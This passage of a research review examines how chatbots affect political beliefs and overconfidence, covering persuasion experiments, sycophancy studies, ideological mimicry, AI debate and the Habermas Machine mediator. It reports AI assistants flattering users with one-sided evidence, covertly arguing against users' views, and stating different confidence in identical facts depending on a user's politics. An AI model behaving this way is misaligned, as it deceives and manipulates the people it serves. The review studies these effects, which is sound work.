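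Experiments on policy have produced a different result. When Aldahoul and colleagues had models discuss a political topic without telling them to argue for a side, people's views didn't detectably move towards the models' leanings. Conspiracy theories are a special case for several reasons.

The first is that accuracy limits which way a model can push a user. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, but that telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced this ability. The same instruction would not protect the minimum wage user, because the chatbot's choice of facts would decide the direction. It could argue accurately against the increase by citing the CBO's central estimate of job losses, or for it by citing the fall in poverty.

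People who are 80% sure of a typical conspiracy theory are almost always overconfident, so nearly any loss of certainty improves their calibration. But someone who is 80% sure that raising the minimum wage would cost some jobs may be about right, and making them less certain could worsen their calibration. The minimum wage dispute is also partly about values, so people may still disagree after they settle the facts, whereas there is little left to argue about once a conspiracy theory is shown to be false.

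The economic beliefs that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied lie between the two cases. Economists largely agree that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, so a chatbot can use evidence to correct the belief that they do. That doesn't mean taxes should be higher. A chatbot that kept to such claims, without recommending a policy, would come closest to using counterargument without steering. It would have to apply the same standard of evidence to claims that each side likes, which would be hard to check over thousands of conversations.

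### Suspicion of bias

People are harder to persuade when they think the chatbot favours the opposing party. Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by that party. The strongest version of the message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party. This version cut the average change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points, and the share of people who reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

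These participants wrote more and argued back more than people who had received no message. The transcripts fit better with people working to defend their side than with people ignoring a source they distrusted, a possibility the researchers had considered.

Other kinds of disclosure have had less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about policies moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert, with no significant difference between the labels. Costello and colleagues' participants changed their minds about as much when they knew the AI would try to persuade them as when they didn't. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation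 gave some protection. Learning that a chatbot is an AI, or even that it has a goal, seems to matter less than suspecting that it works for the other party.

A warning makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. Distrust could also make correction uneven across parties. Among participants who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. If people who hold that suspicion are harder to correct, an accurate chatbot could correct Democrats more and produce a net shift in opinion, even if it treated everyone the same.

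### How often the argument comes up

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to argue about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

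One group kept the ordinary assistant. In the stealth group, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The last group also kept the ordinary assistant but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would shift support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

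The stealth assistant rarely had a chance to make its argument. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page because too few people were hearing the argument. They had also chosen a subject related to jobs and money, which people discuss much more often than abortion or immigration.

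Rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who heard the argument because they were in the stealth group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. A passing mention is also a much weaker treatment than a discussion. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The stealth group was also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

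These results make secret persuasion look less dangerous, but they also suggest a limit on how much counterargument can reduce overconfidence. A chatbot will rarely get to discuss the minimum wage if it waits for someone to mention it, and it will annoy people if it keeps bringing the subject up. The open conversation had a large effect because people discussed the policy at length, which users outside a paid study would have to choose to do.

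Arguing against everyone's position may not be even-handed in practice. The open conversation moved initial supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and initial opponents by only 0.22. With equal numbers on each side, the average would shift by 0.10 standard deviations against the policy, even though the chatbot had the same instructions for everyone. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. They chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues.

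## Chatbots that agree with the user

Everyday chatbots agree with their users' views much more often than they argue against them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 short messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the writer was leaning. On average, every model gave more considerations in favour of the writer's leaning than against it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Training probably contributes to it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the people who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, and the model generalizes from their ratings.

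### Growing surer without learning anything

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. In the paper's account, the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot replies with examples one would expect if it were true. The user takes the examples for a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. Every example may be real, so checking the facts won't reveal that the chatbot chose them to fit the hypothesis.

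Suppose the minimum wage user is weighing two hypotheses. Either four in five past increases led to job losses, or only one in five did. The user gives the first a 60% chance, or odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and asks the chatbot for five examples. An increase that led to job losses is four times as likely under the first hypothesis, so each such example multiplies the odds by four, and each example without job losses divides them by four.

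Now suppose that only one in five increases really cost jobs. A chatbot that picks examples at random will typically show one increase with losses and four without. A sycophantic one picks them as if the user were right, so it typically shows four with losses and one without. The user's odds become

fair chatbot: 1.5 × 4 / 4⁴ ≈ 0.023, a probability of about 2%

sycophantic chatbot: 1.5 × 4⁴ / 4 = 96, a probability of about 99%

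The user's arithmetic was correct, but someone who knew how the sycophantic chatbot chose its examples would have ignored them and stayed at 60%.

The effect can leave a group's average belief unchanged. For example, 100 people might all start out 60% confident that increases usually cost jobs. Sixty tell the chatbot that increases usually do, and forty tell it that they usually don't. After one example each, the 56 people who have seen job losses are 86% confident and the 44 who have seen none are 27% confident, so the average is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general, provided people state each hypothesis as often as the evidence so far makes it probable. As the examples accumulate, about sixty people become almost certain that increases usually cost jobs and about forty that they usually don't, whichever is true.

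This chatbot causes no net shift and treats both sides alike, so it passes two of the earlier tests for not steering. But it makes the group's beliefs less accurate, whether or not increases usually reduce employment. The average Brier score worsens from 0.36 to 0.60 if they don't and from 0.16 to 0.40 if they do.

The proviso matters because people who think a claim is 60% likely may well all say they believe it. If all 100 told the chatbot that increases usually cost jobs, the average would rise to 74% after a single example, and sycophancy would push the group further in the direction it already leaned.

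Users may also make a bolder claim each time the chatbot agrees. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model of this loop by Chandra and colleagues, in which even an ideal Bayesian can spiral into a delusion.

### A guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all.

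Most people test a guess by looking for cases that fit it. Someone who thinks the numbers must go up by two will be pleased to see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule. A sequence like 2-8-14 is more useful because it rules out the guess. The researchers varied how the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
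|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without instructions had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence. Much of that loss was justified, since about 70% of them were wrong at the end, but they were five times as likely to find the rule as users of the chatbot without instructions. More of them dropped out, but not enough to explain the difference.

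In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on how to choose sequences. About 11.8% of that group found the rule, so people did no worse with this chatbot than with the ordinary one.

Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it and look for supporting examples. This could explain the uninstructed chatbot's responses without any tendency to please users, but the effect on users would be the same. People start with firmer beliefs about politics than about a number game, and have usually heard some of the other side's case. The researchers say the effect could therefore be weaker on political subjects, or stronger because developers train models to avoid giving offence on them.

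### Political conversations

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation. Some talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, some to a version that validated their view, and some to a disagreeable version that questioned it. A comparison group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

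Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of users' views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 lowered certainty by about as much when it argued against people's views. For someone who is 90% sure of forecasts that come true 60% of the time, four more points of confidence would worsen the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.36.

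The disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, though Conlon and Schwardmann say the effects of the instructed chatbots, both sycophantic and disagreeable, appeared only sometimes. The model without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, which surprised the researchers. The experiments therefore show effects from chatbots told to validate people, but they do not show that ordinary chatbots make political views more extreme. The UK trials in which GPT-4o supported users' existing beliefs also found little effect, though they did not measure certainty.

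In the third experiment, some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the user. People held more extreme views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that a one-sided choice of facts causes the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation affects how much people enjoy the conversation.

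This fits Batista and Griffiths' account well, since selected evidence matters more than praise in both. However, Iyer reports a comparison between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, so part of the difference may come from unwelcome facts making people less extreme. The lack of a significant difference when the chatbots gave no facts also does not prove that validation has no effect.

### When a sycophantic chatbot moves people the other way

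Few experts expected the result of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The set included how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

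The researchers compared the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no conversation. If sycophancy entrenches people, the gap should have widened, and 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed predicted that it would. The table shows this and other effects relative to having no conversation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect, and everything below the first row is in standard deviations.

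| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22* | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence in their leanings | −0.07* | +0.12* |
| Size of errors, where there was a right answer | −0.12* | −0.10* |
| Certainty about the decision, where there was a right answer | +0.16* | +0.17* |
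| Certainty about the decision, elsewhere | +0.13* | +0.20* |

The more sycophantic chatbot barely changed the gap between the two sides' choices, but it made each side more confident in its initial leaning. Measuring only people's choices would not have shown this effect. The ordinary chatbot moved people towards the other side's choices and also made them more confident in what they finally chose.

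Some of the extra certainty may have been justified, because people who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. The extra certainty from the more sycophantic chatbot looks much less justified. Once the researchers adjust for differences between people and tasks, its effect on errors shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations and is no longer significant, while its effect on certainty stays at 0.17. The ordinary chatbot's small effect on the confidence gap also loses significance with the same adjustment.

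Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy from chatbots and correct for it. If they do, sycophancy keeps users' estimates apart only to the extent that it exceeds what they expect. Suppose a chatbot's unbiased estimate is that a wage rise would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, but it shifts the figure by half a million towards whatever the user believes. It tells someone who fears large losses 1.8 million and someone who expects small ones 0.8 million. If both know about the shift, the first subtracts half a million, the second adds it, and they agree on 1.3 million. If the chatbot shifts its estimate by a million while they still expect half a million, they end up at 1.8 and 0.8 million.

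This could explain why the more sycophantic chatbot did not bring the two sides together. It also fits the finding that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who use AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. The less frequent users may not have learned to discount the chatbot's agreement. But frequent users might differ in other ways, and the experiment did not measure how much flattery participants expected.

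A simpler explanation is that the ordinary chatbot still told people things they had not considered. Although it favoured their leaning, 38% of the considerations it raised opposed it. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more checkable facts. In the number game, by contrast, a chatbot that chose sequences to fit people's guesses gave them no evidence that they were wrong. Mild favouritism may do little harm if the chatbot also presents enough contrary evidence.

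The subject probably matters too, since many people have argued about gun control for years but few have a settled view on how much of $3 to send a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have a larger effect on subjects tied to people's identity. Still, their results are closer to those of Rathje and colleagues than a reader would expect from the headlines. An ordinary chatbot did not push people to extremes in either study, and a chatbot told to be sycophantic made people more confident in their initial view in both.

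### Different answers for different users

Users can discount a chatbot's slant only if they know which way it leans, and they may not realize that they have revealed their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example using "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing only the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with freely downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for three closed models. On a five-point scale, the answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points.

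The researchers call this ideological mimicry. It also occurred when they kept the question the same and added a short biography of the user. Models gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals and more conservative ones to self-described conservatives, and stated ideology affected the answers much more than race, gender, age or education. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

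Some of this adaptation may be harmless. The two phrases for migrants don't mean exactly the same thing, and someone who asks from a particular angle may want an answer from that angle. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. But if the minimum wage user asks about "job-killing wage mandates" and gets a similarly negative answer, they will probably take it as independent confirmation of their view.

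Longer conversations give a model more information about the user. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used another model to simulate users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. The simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology outright. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives.

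The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates what ordinary users would experience. The researchers told each simulated user to try to convince the chatbot, and to keep arguing until it either seemed to agree or clearly never would. Few people who ask about immigration are that persistent. A chatbot could also agree without pandering when the user was right, as with the simulated user who held that vaccines are broadly safe and effective.

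Bisbee and colleagues also found that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims depending on the user's apparent ideology. This is harder to excuse, because the evidence for a claim doesn't depend on who is asking. The chatbots also pandered most to extreme and confrontational users, who are the people most in need of correction if they are more often overconfident.

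Users can reduce the problem a little by asking questions instead of making statements. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from the UK AI Security Institute in which a chatbot was less likely to be sycophantic when it first turned the user's statement into a question. "Would a $15 minimum wage cost jobs?" should therefore get a better answer than "A $15 minimum wage will cost jobs." The benefit is limited because a question's wording can still reveal the user's side, which the chatbot may then mimic.

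### The chatbot people prefer

A chatbot that lowers certainty may have trouble keeping its users. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them when given the option. Participants also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds had one-sided instructions.

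The same preference appears outside politics. When Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss real conflicts from their own lives, a sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to use the model again.

However, people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and were no keener to use it again. The ordinary chatbot already agreed with people most of the time, while Rathje and colleagues' alternative openly challenged them, so both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement. In that case, a company could tone down an extremely sycophantic chatbot without losing users, but would risk losing some by making it challenge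 them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards greater sycophancy in models released since 2024, which suggests that companies are not competing to flatter users more and more.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who suspect bias resist correction. If a chatbot challenged the minimum wage user's forecast, the user could suspect it of bias and resist the challenge, even if its evidence was fair.

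These judgments also make users' ratings a poor test of neutrality when each person rates only their own conversation. A chatbot that told supporters the increase was wise and opponents that it was foolish could get excellent ratings from both. Stray and colleagues' method avoids this by having both sides rate the same answer.

In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, validation made the conversation enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people more extreme. This suggests that a chatbot might keep the conversation enjoyable without making people more extreme if it warmly acknowledged the user's concern about lost jobs and then gave the evidence on both sides. No group in that experiment had such a conversation, so its effect on certainty is unknown. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that supportive comments make opposing arguments easier to accept and found none, although their analysis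 was only correlational. A warm tone might therefore keep the user talking without making the evidence more convincing.

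## Hearing both sides: balanced chatbots, debates between models and mediated groups

A chatbot that agrees with a user's view on the minimum wage leaves out the arguments against it, and one that argues back favours a conclusion. Presenting both sides might avoid both problems. A single chatbot can give the case for each side, two models can debate while the user judges, or a model can mediate between the user and people who disagree.

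### One chatbot giving both cases

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student first talked to one of three GPT-3.5 chatbots for about five minutes. When a student gave a reason, the balanced chatbot replied with one argument for it and one against, the opposing chatbot disagreed, and the reinforcing chatbot agreed.

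Afterwards, 31% of people who used the balanced chatbot had changed their opinion, compared with 59% for the opposing chatbot and 33% for the reinforcing one. These percentages include moves from "agree" to "not sure", so they combine people who lost certainty with people who switched sides.

Oddly, a third of students changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them. Perhaps about that many would have answered differently the second time anyway, in which case the balanced chatbot may have had no effect. There is no way to check, because every student used a chatbot. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the gap between the balanced and opposing chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 53 percentage points, and it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for comparing three chatbots.

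The two-sided chatbot in Aldahoul and colleagues' larger experiment similarly made no detectable difference to people's views. But both results are about people's positions, so they don't show whether a balanced answer makes people less sure.

Probability theory suggests that a balanced chatbot should lower certainty only in users who know the case for their own side better than the case against it. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a minimum wage increase would cost jobs, or odds of 9 to 1. A new argument against this belief, three times as likely to turn up if the belief is false, cuts the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. An equally strong new argument in favour returns them to 9 to 1, but a user who already knew that argument would stay at 75%. Such users are probably common. The method also has the advantage of not making everyone less certain, since a labour economist who already knows both cases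 would have no reason to become less sure.

Balance also seems to preserve trust. Students in Song and colleagues' study rated their trust in the balanced chatbot at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the reinforcing chatbot and 4.6 for the opposing one. The opposing chatbot had instructions to disagree with whatever the student said. It therefore changed sides when students did, which some students found unreliable.

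Somebody still has to decide which arguments and which sides to include. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the students made that choice, because the balanced chatbot responded to whatever they brought up. A user discussing the minimum wage who mentioned only restaurants would hear both sides about restaurants and nothing about poverty. A designer could write a fixed list of topics instead, but would then be choosing what users hear. A two-sided summary also leaves out the views of people who want a different minimum wage in each region, or who would rather top up low pay through the tax system.

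Every rule for dividing space between views has a drawback. Equal space can create false balance on factual questions. Space in proportion to public support would mostly repeat the majority's view, and space in proportion to expert opinion doesn't make sense for questions of value. It seems best to divide space in proportion to expert opinion on forecasts, such as the number of jobs lost, and equally on values, such as whether higher pay for many is worth lost jobs for some.

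### Two models before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The three hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. They asked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In the comparison condition, called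 consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). This comparison favors debate because the consultant was wrong about half the time, and ordinary chatbots are more accurate than that on well-documented facts. Judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant had the right answer and about 37% when it had the wrong one. On those figures, judges would do better with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time, so debate is most useful when people can't tell whether to trust the adviser.

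Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Saying 50% every time would have given them a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. They did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335). The debate judges would have scored 0.21 if they had given every answer 70% confidence.

The results for people with strong prior beliefs are less encouraging than the overall result. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among people who accepted the consensus but only 5 among sceptics, and that 5-point advantage could be due to chance. Both groups began with about 60% of these particular claims right, so being a sceptic didn't mean being wrong about them.

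Splitting the results by how sure judges were at the start is more informative. Among judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, a third switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 62% of those who were less than 40% sure. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the confident group than debate did, though again the difference could be due to chance. Debate did better mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Of the judges who began confident and right, 13% gave up the correct answer after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy.

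*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows that debate can reduce overconfidence while making people more certain. The study used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger flight. Participants first said which of two general beliefs they held, for example that supersonic aircraft had or had never existed. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table shows how often people chose correctly and their average confidence out of 100, for the 92 people in the debate condition and the 80 in the consultancy condition.

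| | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, true general belief | 62% | 70% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 20% | 44% | 61 | 70 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |

Confidence rose by about 10 points after the debates, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed from 17 points to 10. Among people who began with a false general belief, it narrowed from 41 points to 25. After consultancy it widened from 6 points to 25. These gaps are approximate because a confidence rating isn't exactly a probability. Still, measuring only confidence would have made it look as if debate worsened overconfidence.

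The gain in accuracy is uncertain. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and its 9-point lead at the end could be due to chance in groups of this size. The improvement among people with a false general belief was not statistically significant on its own. Carro and colleagues note that earlier studies found debate most helpful when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate may work mostly by giving people information they lack, in which case it would help less with beliefs they already hold firmly.

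The way arguments are presented can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Rhetorical tricks, such as padding an argument or filling it with jargon, moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The order in which the debaters spoke also affected verdicts. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that showing people competing arguments would be enough to protect them from persuasive AI.

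### From factual claims to policy choices

In all three of these studies, one debater was right, but a debate about whether a $15 minimum wage would destroy jobs is different. The CBO's likely range ran from almost no job losses to 3.7 million, so a debater who insists on heavy losses and one who insists on none would each be defending one end of it. A judge who has to pick a winner ends up at one of those ends, although the best-supported answer lies between them. Asking the judge how likely various levels of job loss are would fit the evidence better than asking who won.

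Researchers cannot check whether a debater is right about the values in the dispute. If one model argues that nobody should lose a job so that others can earn more, and another argues that poverty wages are worse, neither benefits from truth being easier to defend, and the more skilful one may win. Judges in Carro and colleagues' debates became more certain, which did little harm because they also became more accurate, but on a question of values there would be no measurable gain in accuracy to justify the extra certainty.

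Debate is therefore more promising for checking factual claims within a policy dispute than for settling the dispute. Two models could argue over whether a study found no job losses, and the user could then decide how much weight to give the answer. But somebody has to choose which claims to debate, and that choice can be as slanted as a chatbot's choice of questions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

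People who disagree about values may still be able to find something they all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind to help them do so. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

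1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
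5. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements, which the members rank.
6. The members choose between the original winner and the best revised statement.

Members never talk to each other, unlike the people whom Li and colleagues' questioning chatbot prepared for a group discussion.

The voting rule can select a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose the drafts on the minimum wage are to raise it now (A), to raise it slowly (B), or to leave it alone (C). Two members rank them A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. In head-to-head votes, B beats both A and C by three to two, so it wins although only one member ranks it first. The compromise wins here only if someone in the majority that favors a raise prefers it to A. If the third member had also ranked them A, B, C, A would have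 beaten both B and C by three to two, and the two opponents of a raise would have got their last choice.

### Less divided, and which way they moved

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, although the machine needed only seconds to write each statement. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

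Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

In a separate comparison, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change, so hearing other views was evidently not enough to change it. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won.

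A mediator could produce agreement by ignoring the minority, so Tessler and colleagues checked how much weight the statements gave each side. They used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then treated the group statement as a weighted average:

statement = *w* × (minority's position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority's position)

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their views had a weight *w* of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the criticisms, *w* rose to 0.36, so the minority had slightly more than its proportional share of the final wording. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, this would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

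Even when a text gave extra weight to the minority, group members' own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Opinion also shifted across groups. In a representative sample of 200 people in the UK, support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. These shifts would count as steering under the definition that forbids any net shift. But the researchers found no sign that people moved towards a side because the machine's statements favoured it, which is some evidence that the machine treated the sides equally. Everyone in this sample used the machine, so it is unclear how much their views would have changed if they had thought about the questions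 without it.

### Objections to AI mediation

Several of the same researchers discuss the method's weaknesses in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). For example, if the model wrongly predicts how people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views would rank the drafts, it will select drafts that suit everyone else. The researchers suggest showing members the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

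The system also doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that a wage rise would eliminate tens of millions of jobs, it can write a clear statement that repeats the error. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by giving participants balanced briefings and letting them question experts, but the British groups had neither. The researchers propose adding an AI assistant to supply reliable information, but the assistant's choice of facts could steer the group.

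People might also misrepresent their opinions to influence the result. For example, an opponent of the increase could pretend to want the minimum wage abolished, hoping to shift the compromise in that direction. The experiments gave participants little reason to do this, but a real decision about wages would give them one.

In a group of a thousand people, a statement that everyone can accept may be too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily verify that it reflects what the participants wrote. The researchers suggest finding agreement within each of a hundred virtual tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, so that people can inspect the statements at each stage.

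Private mediation protects people from social pressure, but it also removes personal contact that might build trust between them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. This matters when people have to live with a decision as well as agree on its wording, because two neighbours who sign the same statement about the minimum wage may still have no respect for each other's judgment.

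### Agreement is not doubt

Someone can endorse a group statement without becoming any less sure of their own view. An opponent of a large wage rise might be 95% certain that it would eliminate millions of jobs, and a supporter might be 95% certain that it would eliminate none. Both might accept that "any increase should be gradual and should protect small businesses", but their forecasts would be as far apart as before. The 2026 review describes common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply.

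Participants' reports suggest that much of the agreement was of this kind. In 60% of discussions they said their view hadn't changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of discussions they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. The 60% and the two thirds must overlap, so in at least a quarter of discussions people preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of mind. The statement may have been broad enough to include their view, or just better written.

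Compromise can be valuable without reducing overconfidence, and some group statements could help with both. For example, a group might agree that low pay is a problem but say that its members disagree about how many jobs would be lost if pay were raised. That would at least show each member that the forecast is disputed. Researchers would have to ask separately whether the statement made members less sure of their own forecasts.

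Agreement could even make people more certain. When a divided group of five becomes unanimous, a member may take the other four opinions as independent confirmation. But if they all changed their views after reading the same statement, their opinions are no longer independent. By Ortoleva and Snowberg's formula, five opinions with a correlation of 0.8 carry only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Anyone who counts them as five independent opinions will be too certain, even if the statement is fair.

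## Whether many users' views become more alike

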